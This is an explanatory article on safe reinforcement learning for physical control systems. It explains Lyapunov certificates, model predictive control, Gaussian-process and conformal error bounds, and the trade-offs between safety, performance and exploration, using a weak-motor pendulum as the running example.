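# Safe reinforcement learning with Lyapunov functions and model predictive control: performance and exploration

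## The control problem and three questions to ask of a method

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how a machine can learn to control a physical system without causing damage while it learns. It draws on reinforcement learning and control theory. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Control theory is an older engineering discipline whose practitioners usually start from equations for a system and prove properties of its behaviour. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) traces both fields to dynamic programming, a way of computing decisions that accounts for their later consequences. The goal in reinforcement learning is to maximise performance, while in control theory it is often to keep a system stable or make it follow a set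 path.

On a real machine, learning and safety conflict because a learner improves by trying actions, some of which will break the machine. One line of research addresses this with two tools from control theory. A Lyapunov function, roughly a height map over the system's states, lets an engineer certify a region in which a controller keeps the system safe. Model predictive control (MPC) plans some steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. In its safe versions, every plan includes a way back to safety.

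### A pendulum with a weak motor

A standard test case is a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, simulated one with the equation of motion

$$ml^2\ddot{\psi} = mgl\sin\psi - \lambda\dot{\psi} + u,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle from upright, $m$ the mass, $l$ the length, $g$ the acceleration of gravity, $\lambda$ a friction coefficient and $u$ the torque from the motor. The gravity term pushes the pendulum away from upright and grows as it leans. The torque has a ceiling, so beyond some angle the pendulum falls whatever the motor does. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, had earlier used a pendulum of 0.15 kg and 0.5 m. At 30 degrees gravity exerts a torque of about 0.37 newton-metres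 on a pendulum of that size. A motor that can supply 0.37 and no more will never raise it from rest at a wider angle, and if the pendulum is still moving outward the point of no return comes sooner.

The *state* of this system is therefore a pair of numbers, the angle and the angular velocity. Both are needed because a pendulum that is falling fast at 10 degrees will move differently from one that is on its way back at 10 degrees. The *action* is the torque. The *dynamics* are the function $f$ that gives the next state from the current state and action, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action for each state. Engineers usually know part of $f$. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues write $f$ as the sum of a prior model and an unknown error, and in their experiment the prior model has too low a mass and no friction.

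A *cost* $\ell(x,u)$ describes the task. It is zero when the pendulum stands upright and still with the motor idle, and positive otherwise; a common choice adds up weighted squares of the deviation and the torque. A policy's performance from a starting state $x_0$ is the discounted sum of the costs it runs up,

$$J^\pi(x_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \ell(x_t, \pi(x_t)),$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a cost ten steps away counts for about a third of the same cost now. If the dynamics are noisy, one takes the average of this sum. Reinforcement learning papers often speak of rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed, and maximise where control papers minimise.

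If $f$ were known exactly, finding a good policy would be a computational problem, though sometimes a very hard one. Reinforcement learning starts without $f$. In *model-based* reinforcement learning, the program fits a model of the dynamics to the transitions it has observed, uses the model to choose a policy, and keeps revising both. Berkenkamp's doctoral thesis, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), contrasts this with the usual engineering routine of identifying the system first and optimising afterwards. That routine performs badly during identification and spends effort on states irrelevant to the task.

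Most learning algorithms collect their data by acting partly at random. Given enough time they try every action, which lets them find the best ones but also makes them likely to violate a safety requirement. With the weak motor, a few random torques in the same direction may be enough to cause a fall. A simulation can be reset after a fall, but a car or a drone may not get a second attempt.

Berkenkamp separates the danger of not knowing the dynamics from the danger that the designer has written down the wrong objective, in which case the system would misbehave even with a perfect model. Lyapunov and MPC methods address the first danger. They assume that somebody has correctly specified what counts as unsafe.

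### What counts as safe

Control theorists have two main ways of specifying it. One is *stability*. A goal state is stable under a policy if starting the system close enough to the goal keeps it as close as one likes, and asymptotically stable if the system also converges to the goal. The *region of attraction* of a policy is a set of states such that the system, started anywhere in the set, stays in it and converges to the goal. For the pendulum, this is a patch around the upright position in the plane of angles and velocities. A learner that changes its policy also changes the set of states from which it can recover, and an update that appears to improve the policy can shrink that set.

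The other is *constraint satisfaction*, which means that the state and the action must each stay inside an allowed set at every step. For example, the pendulum must never lean more than 20 degrees. Neither property implies the other. A pendulum that rocks forever between 15 degrees left and 15 degrees right meets the constraint but never converges. One that swings out to 25 degrees and then settles upright converges but breaks the constraint. An engineer can get both properties by finding a region of attraction that lies entirely inside the allowed set, and much of the Lyapunov literature does this. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) argues that safety doesn't require convergence, so requiring it is *conservative*, meaning that it rules out some safe behaviour and so reduces performance or reach.

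Whichever specification one picks, noise and unknown dynamics mean that safety can usually be guaranteed only with some probability, and the strength of the guarantee depends heavily on what that probability applies to. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a survey by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), ranks guarantees by strength and puts safety *in expectation* near the bottom. This guarantee assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour and requires that the total cost of a run, averaged over runs, not exceed a threshold. Suppose the pendulum incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends fallen over, runs last 100 steps and the threshold is 1. A policy that leaves the pendulum fallen for the whole of one run in every hundred, and keeps it up in the rest, meets the requirement exactly. Berkenkamp calls expected safety generally less desirable because a system can satisfy it and still violate its constraints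 frequently.

A stronger guarantee bounds the probability of failure *at each time step*, but failure over a whole run can still be likely. If the chance of failure is 1% per step and the steps are independent, the pendulum survives 100 steps with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so it falls in about 63% of runs. Over 1,000 steps it almost certainly falls. Real failures tend to cluster, because a pendulum close to falling at one step is probably close to falling at the next, so the probability of a fall within 100 steps could be much lower than 63%. Without the independence assumption, a 1% chance of failure at each step implies only that this probability is between 1% and 100%.

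The owner of the machine wants a guarantee that holds *jointly over the whole run*, meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$, no step fails. One way to get it is the union bound: the chance of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the separate chances. Limiting the failure chance of each of 100 steps to 0.05% keeps the chance for the whole run to at most 5%, even if the failures are not independent. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) derives its guarantee over a run in this way. With this method, longer runs need stricter limits on each step. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues avoid this by assuming a learned model whose error bounds hold jointly for all states, actions and times with probability $1-\delta$. If the bounds hold, every safety proof that rests on them also holds, however long the machine runs.

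Guarantees can also combine these notions. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that, with high probability, their algorithm respects its safety threshold in every episode (one attempt at the task from a fresh start). This guarantee is joint across episodes, but within each episode the threshold applies to an expected cost.

### Two tools, and what they need at the start

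A Lyapunov function $v$ is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step under the policy: $v(f(x,\pi(x))) < v(x)$. The usual picture is a bowl with the goal at the bottom. If $v$ falls from every state below a certain height (the goal aside), a system that starts there cannot climb out and must eventually reach the bottom, so these states form a region of attraction. This lets us prove a claim about infinitely long trajectories by checking single steps. Vernade and colleagues describe finding $v$ as hard work that demands skill and experience. For many mechanical systems energy is a good candidate, though not for a pendulum whose goal is the upright position, where its potential energy is highest. Another candidate is the total future cost $J^\pi$. Vernade and colleagues show that in a linear system with quadratic costs and no discounting, the total future cost under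 the best policy falls at each step by exactly that step's cost, which makes it a Lyapunov function. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues use the future cost as their candidate for the pendulum. The same function can therefore certify safety and measure performance.

At every step, MPC chooses an action by solving an optimisation problem rather than applying a fixed policy formula. It finds the sequence of actions over the next $N$ steps that minimises the cost predicted by the model, subject to the constraints. It then applies the first action, observes the resulting state, and solves the problem again. Because the constraints cover only the planned steps, a ten-step plan can keep the pendulum within 20 degrees throughout and still leave it moving so fast that no torque can keep it within that limit on the eleventh. Safe versions therefore add a *terminal constraint*, which requires each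 plan to end in a set of states from which a known controller can take over. If the model is uncertain, the plan must also satisfy the constraints in the worst case, which Brunke and colleagues report usually leads to poor performance. Learning helps by reducing the set of cases the plan must allow for.

Lyapunov and MPC methods both need a safe starting point, because a learner that knows nothing about the system cannot rule out that its first action will be fatal. Lyapunov methods start with a policy that stabilises the system in a small region, and MPC methods start with a *safe set*, from which a *backup controller* can keep the system within its constraints. For their pendulum, Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues assumed an initial safe region of angles within 5 degrees of upright and angular velocities of up to 10 degrees per second in either direction. A small region was sensible because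 the prior model, which had the wrong mass and friction, overestimated the safe region and included states from which the pendulum falls.

Berkenkamp argues that requiring a safe starting policy doesn't assume the problem away, because the policy can be arbitrarily bad at the task. A car that stands still or crawls along the middle of its lane is safe, but the learner can't find out from either whether the car can take a corner at speed. I think the drawback is that someone has to supply the safe policy and vouch for it, and no later guarantee is more reliable than that assurance.

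### Performance, exploration and the charge of neglect

A controller that keeps a pendulum within its first 5 degrees is safe but learns almost nothing, so we ask three questions of every method of this kind. Is it safe while it learns, and in which of the senses above? How well does it do the task? Does it gather the data it needs?

The answers depend on one another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees*, describe the tension between the first two, noting that pursuing performance alone may harm safety, while a cautious exploration policy degrades performance. The need for data adds a further difficulty. An ordinary learner can try promising behaviour immediately, but a safe one may first have to study manoeuvres it already knows to be poor, such as recovering from a wider lean, because only they can show that the promising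 behaviour is safe. Vignola and colleagues note that optimism, the usual remedy for timid exploration, is not sufficient under constraints, since the set of policies known to be safe may never grow enough to include the best one. Without the right data, a robot may also fail to finish its task, so Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, set out to prove sufficient exploration as well as safety.

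A standing complaint about safe learning is that it neglects optimisation. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, made a similar complaint about earlier work in which both the reward and the safety limits are unknown, citing a 2018 paper of Wachi's as the example. They wrote that this work guaranteed safety but that the resulting policy was "not necessarily near-optimal". They add that the safest action for a planetary rover is often to stay where it is, which would defeat the purpose of sending it. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* instead says that safety and stability always come before optimality in practice. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one can insist on safety first and still ask how good a policy is compared with other safe policies.

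Saying that a method "neglects optimisation" can mean at least two things, and one may be true of a method when the other is not. The first is that the method has no performance objective. The idealised algorithm of Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues has none. Its policy step looks for the policy with the largest certifiable region of attraction, and they say that it considers only safety. Two policies that recover the pendulum from the same states therefore count as equal, even if one takes ten times as long.

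A method may also have *an objective without a guarantee*. The practical version of the same algorithm minimises an estimate of the future cost, with a penalty for breaking the Lyapunov condition. It keeps the safety guarantee but loses the guarantee of full exploration. In simulation, the learned policy did far better than the initial one. The theory does not bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best safe policy, so although this version optimises for performance, it offers no proof that performance will be good.

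A method escapes the complaint in both forms if its policy is *provably near-optimal*, meaning that its cost is within a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the lowest cost any policy can achieve while meeting the safety constraints:

$$J^{\hat\pi} \le J^{\pi^\star} + \varepsilon.$$

We compare the method with the best *safe* policy $\pi^\star$, so it isn't penalized for missing performance that the constraints rule out. Vignola and colleagues prove a result of this kind for unknown dynamics. It holds after a finite number of episodes, given a safe initial policy and smoothness assumptions on the dynamics. Their safety guarantee holds in expectation, which may not be enough for the pendulum.

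## Learning a model with bounds on its error

Safety guarantees for unknown dynamics hold only if the learned model's error bounds are correct. Bounds that are too wide are also a problem, because the controller then cannot rule out that the pendulum would fall if it leaned further.

The learner doesn't have to start from nothing. In symbols, the sum of prior model $h$ and unknown error $g$ that Berkenkamp and colleagues use is

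$$f(x,u) = h(x,u) + g(x,u).$$

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, make the same split in a method built on MPC. After each step, the learner subtracts $h$'s predicted state from the measured state to get a noisy measurement of $g$. For the pendulum, it learns one error for the angle and one for the angular velocity. Where it has no data, it uses $h$'s prediction.

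### Fitting a Gaussian process to the error

Both groups learn $g$ with a *Gaussian process* (GP), a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every input. Here an input $z = (x,u)$ consists of a state and an action. The user supplies a *kernel* $k(z,z')$, the covariance between the values of $g$ at two inputs before any data arrive. This covariance typically shrinks as the inputs get farther apart, so the choice of kernel is an assumption about how quickly the error can vary. Both groups combine a linear kernel, which suits errors that grow in proportion to velocity, such as missing friction, with a Matérn kernel, which allows for less regular errors.

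After $n$ noisy measurements, collected in a vector $y_n$, the GP's prediction and variance at an input $z$ are

$$\mu_n(z) = k_n(z)^\top (K_n + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I)^{-1} y_n,$$

$$\sigma_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_n(z)^\top (K_n + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I)^{-1} k_n(z).$$

The vector $k_n(z)$ holds the kernel values between $z$ and the measured inputs, the matrix $K_n$ holds the kernel values between pairs of measured inputs, and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The data reduce the model's variance at $z$ from its prior value $k(z,z)$.

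With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, a single measurement reduces the variance at the measured input to $1 - 1/1.01 \approx 0.0099$, a standard deviation of about 0.10. At an input whose correlation with the measured one is 0.5, the variance is $1 - 0.25/1.01 \approx 0.75$ and the standard deviation is 0.87, only about an eighth below its prior value. If the measurement was 0.8, the predictions at the two inputs are 0.79 and 0.40.

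As long as the kernel stays fixed, the model's variance depends on where the learner measures but not on the values it measures. A planner can therefore calculate, before running an experiment, how much it would reduce the model's uncertainty. But the error bars also do not widen when measurements disagree sharply with the model's predictions.

### From a standard deviation to a guarantee

The standard deviation describes the uncertainty on the assumption that nature drew $g$ at random from the GP. But the error of a real pendulum's model is one fixed function, and a safety proof needs a statement about that function. With $\mu_n$ now including the prior model, the statement is that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

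$$|f(z) - \mu_n(z)| \le \beta_n\, \sigma_n(z) \quad \text{for all } z \text{ and all } n.$$

A model for which this holds is called *calibrated*. The probability is over the noise in the data. If $\delta = 0.05$ and one repeated the whole experiment many times on the same pendulum, the bounds would contain the true dynamics everywhere and at all times in at least 95% of the repetitions.

Berkenkamp, Koller and their colleagues give the scaling factor as

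$$\beta_n = B + 4\sigma_{\text{noise}}\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The number $B$ is an upper bound on the complexity of $g$, measured by its norm in the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS) of the kernel. This space contains the weighted sums $\sum_i \alpha_i k(z, z_i)$ whose weights shrink fast enough. The norm is small for a function that varies as slowly as the kernel implies and large for one that varies faster. For example, if $g$ equals 0.1 at two inputs whose correlation is 0.9, its norm can be as low as 0.10, but if $g$ equals 0.1 at one and −0.1 at the other, its norm is at least 0.45. Without noise, $\beta_n$ equals $B$.

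The square root accounts for the noise. It contains the *information capacity* $\gamma_n$ (no relation to the discount factor), which is the most information that $n$ measurements could give about $g$. For the single measurement above, $\gamma_1 = \tfrac12\ln(1 + 1/0.01) \approx 2.3$. A second measurement at the same input would add only 0.34, whereas one at an unrelated input would add another 2.3. For many common kernels, $\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than the number of measurements. Koller and colleagues note that computing it exactly is intractable in general, but a greedy procedure gives an upper estimate.

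With $B = 1$, noise of 0.1, $\gamma_n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $\beta = 1 + 0.4\sqrt{54.0} \approx 3.9$. Making $\delta$ ten times smaller raises $\beta$ only to 4.0, while increasing $B$ to 10 would raise it to 12.9. In this example, $\beta$ depends much more on what the user assumes about complexity than on the confidence level.

The formula requires the noise variance entered in the GP formulas to be at least 1, however small the real noise. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) states this condition for a version with $\sqrt2$ in place of the 4. The example above entered 0.01, which does not meet the condition. This matters when sensors are accurate. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the GP uses the matching variance. After one measurement, almost all the remaining error at the measured input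 comes from the noise, so a typical error is one posterior standard deviation. For $B = 1$ the formula gives $\beta \approx 1.1$, and the bound fails about a quarter of the time instead of one time in twenty.

An older result, from a 2013 thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, avoids the condition and also does away with $\gamma_n$. With a matching noise variance it reads

$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{\ln\det(I + K_n/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2) + 2\ln(1/\delta)},$$

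where the determinant measures the information in the data the learner has actually collected. If those data carry the full 50 units of the example, $\beta$ comes to 11.3 rather than 3.9. Wide bounds have a price. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) reports a comparison of several bounds inside the same safe controller, on a system with a one-dimensional state, and in that comparison Abbasi-Yadkori's bound led to the lowest success rate.

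### Fixing β at 2

In their experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues set $\beta = 2$ instead of using the formula, because they consider the theoretical bounds conservative and want the system to learn from less data. Koller and colleagues follow them. Fiedler and colleagues list related work that uses fixed values of 2, 3 or 4.

Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a condition that holds with high probability at each state separately, but not jointly over all states. Even the guarantee at a single state needs an assumption, for example that $g$ is a random draw from the GP. Its value at any one input would then lie within two standard deviations of the prediction with probability 95.4%. On a grid of 1,000 states, one would expect about 45 to lie outside their bounds, and a certificate for a region needs the bounds to hold at every state in it. A violated bound does not have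 to cause a fall, since the true dynamics may deviate in a harmless direction or by too little to matter. The pendulum in their simulation never fell, but this is an observation about one simulated system, and the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Fiedler and colleagues tested the habit of setting $\beta = 2$ in *safe Bayesian optimisation*, a related technique that tunes a controller's settings by trial and uses the GP to try only settings it can show to be above a safety threshold. They generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and, for each, 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements. On average, the true function left the bounds at one or more points for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the largest possible for that average, so the bound must have failed almost every time for some functions and hardly ever for others.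 They then ran a standard algorithm, SafeOpt, 10,000 times on one such function, and 2,862 runs tried an unsafe setting. The test is harsh, because a norm of 10 calls for a $\beta$ of at least 10 and the measurements in the first experiment covered only a quarter of the range on which the bound was checked. We can't infer from it how often $\beta = 2$ fails on a pendulum, but it does show that the heuristic can fail often, and $\beta$ can't be tuned on a real machine by watching for crashes.

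Returning to the formula helps only if $B$ and the kernel are right. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) ran SafeOpt on a function whose true norm was 5. It tried unsafe settings when the norm was guessed to be 1, and with a guess of 25 it stayed safe but did not find the optimum in the iterations it had. A wrong kernel can be worse than a wrong $B$. As Fiedler and colleagues point out, a kernel from the right family may still have the wrong parameters, and the true function may then lie outside the RKHS. This can happen when the kernel assumes that the error varies more slowly than it does. No value of $B$ is then large enough for the theorem to apply. In practice users often re-fit the kernel's parameters as data arrive, and the theory for doing so is still at an early stage.

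### Bounds that do not need B in advance

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that no known method derives $B$, the bound on the norm, from the kind of prior knowledge engineers usually have. For example, an engineer may know the mass, friction and motor of a machine but have no way to calculate $B$ from them. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) still lists finding a reliable bound that is not overly conservative as an open problem. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses the determinant formula and assumes that $B$ is known.

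Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm bound $B$ from data. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions from the RKHS that agree with the measurements up to noise. It discards roughly the largest 8% of their norms and takes the largest remaining norm as $B$, but never lowers $B$ between steps. With their settings, this guarantees that all trials are safe with a probability of about 89%, at 99% confidence in the sampling. In a test, the estimate was too low for two of 200 artificial functions. On a real rotary pendulum, the algorithm improved a balancing controller over 30 trials, all of them safe.

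The proof replaces the known $B$ with another assumption, that the norm of the true function behaves like one more draw from the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this amounts to a prior belief about the function. The approach is also circular, because the data come only from settings already known to be safe, while the function may vary fastest in the unsafe region. They therefore estimate separate norms for small neighbourhoods of the data, since the learner needs no bound in regions it will not enter. These results concern a performance score as a function of controller settings, and extending them to a model of the dynamics would need further work. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) instead infers the norm, or an upper bound on it, from how the approximation error shrinks as samples accumulate.

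Fiedler and colleagues prefer to leave $B$ out of the safety argument. Their algorithm, LoSBO, relies on a bound on the noise and on a *Lipschitz constant*, an upper bound on how fast a function's output can change with its input. They argue that engineers can interpret this constant and check it. Tokmak and colleagues reply that it is just as unknown as $B$ and about as hard to estimate. Their reply seems too strong for the dynamics of a pendulum, because ranges for the mass, length and friction do give a Lipschitz constant. It is more convincing when the function maps a controller setting to a score for a whole run.

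One can also accept the Bayesian assumption and treat $g$ as a random draw from the GP. *Streaming Generated Gaussian Process Experts for Online Learning and Control* (2025) does this for a tracking controller, using a 2019 bound by Lederer and colleagues. The probability then covers the draw of the function as well as the noise, so the guarantee holds on average over functions drawn from the GP and may fail for the actual system being controlled. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review, recommends non-Bayesian bounds wherever robust safety guarantees are required.

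### Measuring the error instead: conformal prediction

*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models the unknown error without $\beta$, $B$ or a GP. It treats the error as *control-affine*, meaning the sum of a part that depends on the state and a part proportional to the action. The physics of many robots has this form. The model is fitted by regression on 100 random features, which approximates a GP with less computation. Such approximations tend to underestimate uncertainty, so the method ignores the model's error bars and measures its errors as the robot runs.

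The safety condition uses a margin that is positive inside the safe set and must not shrink by more than 70% in one step. At every step, the learner records how far its predicted slack in this condition exceeded the actual slack. For a failure rate of 2%, it finds the value that 98% of these differences stay below, and accepts the next action only if the predicted slack is at least that large. This method, *conformal prediction*, works with any model but assumes that new errors resemble the recorded ones. A robot that keeps changing its model and visiting new states breaks that assumption. The adaptive version therefore adjusts the permitted failure rate after every step, so its bounds, unlike the GP's variance, respond to unexpectedly large errors. With an adjustment rate of 0.05, for example, a miss (an error above the bound) lowers the permitted failure rate by 0.049, which widens the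 bounds, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Since 49 hits cancel one miss, misses settle at about 2% of steps.

Zhou and colleagues state that the model's error stays within its bound with a probability of at least 98% at each step. The update rule alone supports only a weaker guarantee, which limits the average rate of misses over a long run, and those misses could cluster when the robot enters unfamiliar states. Neither guarantee ensures that the bound holds at every step of a run.

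In simulation, whole runs were still nearly always safe. The test systems were a cart that balances a pole, whose model had wrong values for both masses and the pole's length, and a quadrotor, whose model had the wrong mass and left out the wind. Each experiment had 100 runs, and a run counted as safe if the robot stayed in the safe set throughout training.

| Controller | Cart and pole: safe runs | Quadrotor: safe runs |
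|---|---|---|
| LC³, a learner with no safety constraint | 0% | 0% |
| Safety condition, model taken as exact | 19% | 0% |
| Safety condition with conformal bounds | 100% | 98% |

The full method's violation rates are thus 0% and 2%. The authors interpret these as meeting the 2% target, but the target is per step and these rates are per run. The method did better than its guarantee partly because a miss is often harmless, since the model may have erred on the cautious side or the margin may have shrunk too fast without reaching zero.

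The evidence on task performance is more limited. The learned model earned about as much reward on the cart as a planner that knew the true dynamics, and it converged in roughly 10 episodes, but this comparison was run without the conformal safety constraint. With the constraint on, the quadrotor tracked a figure-eight more accurately than it did under LC³. The control-affine form also cuts the time needed to compute each safe action for the cart from 2.51 milliseconds to 0.38. The method has not yet been tested on a physical robot.

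### Neural network ensembles

GPs become slow as data accumulate, which is one reason to use neural networks instead. An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their average is used as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty. The spread tends to be smaller where data are plentiful, but it isn't guaranteed to exceed the error. If the training data include only leans of up to 5 degrees, the networks may all make the same wrong prediction at 20 degrees, and the small spread would then understate the error.

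The safety proofs allow ensembles. Berkenkamp and colleagues need a GP only for their exploration results, and their safety results hold for any calibrated model. Prajapat and colleagues also allow other probabilistic models with the same kind of error bound, but they add a second condition to ensure that exploration finishes in finite time. With an ensemble, the safety guarantee is therefore conditional on some multiple of the spread covering the true error at every state and action. The formula for $\beta$ gives this multiple for a GP once $B$ is known, but the user of an ensemble has to choose it by checking predictions against data, which is informative only about states like those in the data. Conformal bounds work with any model, including an ensemble, but their guarantee limits how often they fail without ruling out failure.

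## Certifying safe states with a Lyapunov function

A calibrated model gives bounds on where the pendulum can be one step from now. These bounds and a Lyapunov function can together certify a region of attraction.

### Why one step is enough

For a height $c > 0$, the *level set* $\mathcal{V}(c)$ consists of all states with $v(x) \le c$. Suppose this set is closed and bounded, and $v$, the dynamics and the policy are all continuous. If $v(f(x,\pi(x))) < v(x)$ at every state in the set except the goal, then $\mathcal{V}(c)$ is a region of attraction.

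A system that starts in the set where $v(x) \le c$ never leaves it. Each step from a state in the set lowers $v$, so the next state is also in the set, and the same argument applies to every later state.

The proof of convergence uses the values $v(x_0), v(x_1), \dots$ along a trajectory. They keep falling but cannot go below zero, so they approach some limit $r$. If $r$ were positive, the trajectory would stay forever in the ring of states with $r \le v(x) \le c$, which excludes the goal. The drop in $v$ is positive everywhere on this ring, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set attains its minimum, so each step would lower $v$ by at least some fixed $m > 0$. After more than $c/m$ steps, $v$ would be negative, which is impossible. The limit is therefore zero, and since $v$ is zero only at the goal, the system converges there.

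The decrease has to hold throughout a level set. If it held only on an arbitrary set of states, the system could move from that set to a state outside it where $v$ is lower, and $v$ could then rise again. A level set prevents this because it contains every state with a lower value.

### Checking an uncertain model on a grid

With a learned model the next state is uncertain, and so is its value. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore bound the value from above. The true next state lies within $\beta\sigma$ of the predicted one, and $v$ can change by at most its Lipschitz constant $L_v$ times that distance, so the next value is at most

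$$u(x) = v(\mu(x,\pi(x))) + L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x,\pi(x)).$$

If $u(x) < v(x)$ at every state in the level set except the goal, the theorem applies with the same probability as the error bounds.

A computer cannot test infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues test the points of a grid. Let $\tau$ be the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the coordinates. Passing the test at a grid point must guarantee that the Lyapunov function decreases at every state within $\tau$ of that point.

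Moving from the grid point to such a state changes the policy's action by at most $L_\pi\tau$. State and action together then change by at most $(L_\pi + 1)\tau$, the next state by $L_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$, and the next state's value by $L_v L_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$. The value at the starting state changes as well, by up to $L_v\tau$. The test at each grid point must leave room for both changes:

$$u(x) < v(x) - L\tau, \qquad L = L_v L_f(L_\pi + 1) + L_v.$$

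A policy that reacts sharply to small changes in the state has a large $L_\pi$ and needs a larger margin. In their experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues reduced the margin by using the local slope of $v$ instead of its steepest slope anywhere, which preserves the guarantee. Their theorem requires the test only at grid points inside the level set. Strictly, it should also require the test at grid points just outside the set whose cells overlap it, since one of these may be the nearest grid point to a state near the edge.

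### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a system has a single state variable $x$ and the goal is at zero. The model predicts the next state as $1.2x + u$, and the policy is $u = -0.7x$, so the predicted next state is $0.5x$. The model's error bound is $0.2x^2$, which is small near the goal, where the learner has data, and grows farther out. Let $v(x) = |x|$, so that $L_v = 1$, and assume the true dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.2. Then $L = 1.2 \times 1.7 + 1 = 3.04$.

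This system is simple enough to check by hand, without a grid. The next value is at most $0.5|x| + 0.2x^2$, which is below $|x|$ as long as $|x| < 2.5$. Beyond that point, we cannot use the model to rule out that the state moves away from the goal.

On a grid with $\tau = 0.05$, the points can be 0.1 apart. The margin is $3.04 \times 0.05 = 0.152$, and the test becomes

$$0.5|x| + 0.2x^2 < |x| - 0.152,$$

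which holds from about 0.35 to 2.15. More data and a finer grid improve this result in different ways. Halving the error bound moves the upper limit to about 4.7 but the lower one only to 0.33. Halving $\tau$ instead moves the lower limit to 0.16 and the upper one only to 2.34. With $\tau$ much above 0.10, no state passes at all.

No grid can close the gap around the goal completely, because $v$ is already zero at the goal and cannot drop by the required margin close to it. The initial safe policy has to cover this region, whose states Berkenkamp and colleagues count as certified from the start. In the example, this policy is a local controller that must be known to work at least for $|x| \le 0.35$. The grid certificate then guarantees that the system reaches the gap, and the local controller takes it to the goal. Assuming such a controller exists is reasonable for many machines because engineers'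 models are usually accurate near the goal. Without one, the worst possible next state from anywhere in the gap is still only about 0.20 from the goal, so the system stays close even though convergence is unproven.

### Energy and future cost as candidates

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) traces the earliest combination of the two fields to work by Perkins and colleagues. In that work, engineers used Lyapunov functions to design several controllers, and the learner only decided when to switch between them, so every policy it could learn was safe. A learner that is allowed to change the controller itself needs a candidate Lyapunov function $v$ that suits policies nobody designed in advance.

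Energy becomes a candidate even for the upright pendulum if the controller reshapes it. A torque $u = -k\psi - d\dot\psi$ acts like a spring and a damper attached to the pendulum. The pendulum's own energy plus that of the imaginary spring is

$$E = \tfrac12 ml^2\dot\psi^2 + \tfrac12 k\psi^2 - mgl(1-\cos\psi),$$

which has its minimum at the upright position if $k > mgl$. It falls at the rate $(\lambda + d)\dot\psi^2$, as long as the motor can supply the torque. But at each turning point the velocity is zero and the energy momentarily stops falling. A single short step from there lowers it by almost nothing, so a grid test with a positive margin fails.

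The policy's total future cost $J$ is often a better candidate. Without discounting, it falls by each step's cost in nonlinear systems as well as linear ones. (Berkenkamp and colleagues make this argument but print the inequality with its sign reversed.) With discounting, $J(x) = \ell(x,\pi(x)) + \gamma J(x')$, where $x'$ is the next state, and rearranging gives

$$J(x) - J(x') = \ell(x,\pi(x)) - (1-\gamma)\,J(x'),$$

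so $J$ falls only if the cost of the current step exceeds $(1-\gamma)$ times the next value.

This can fail when later costs are higher than the current one. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose that a fallen pendulum incurs a cost of 1 per step forever. Its value is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. If the step just before has a cost of 0.5, the value there is $0.5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.5$, so $J$ rises as the pendulum hits the ground. Without discounting, both values would be infinite and no level set would contain either state. Discounting makes the value finite even where the pendulum never recovers, so a finite value does not prove that a state is safe.

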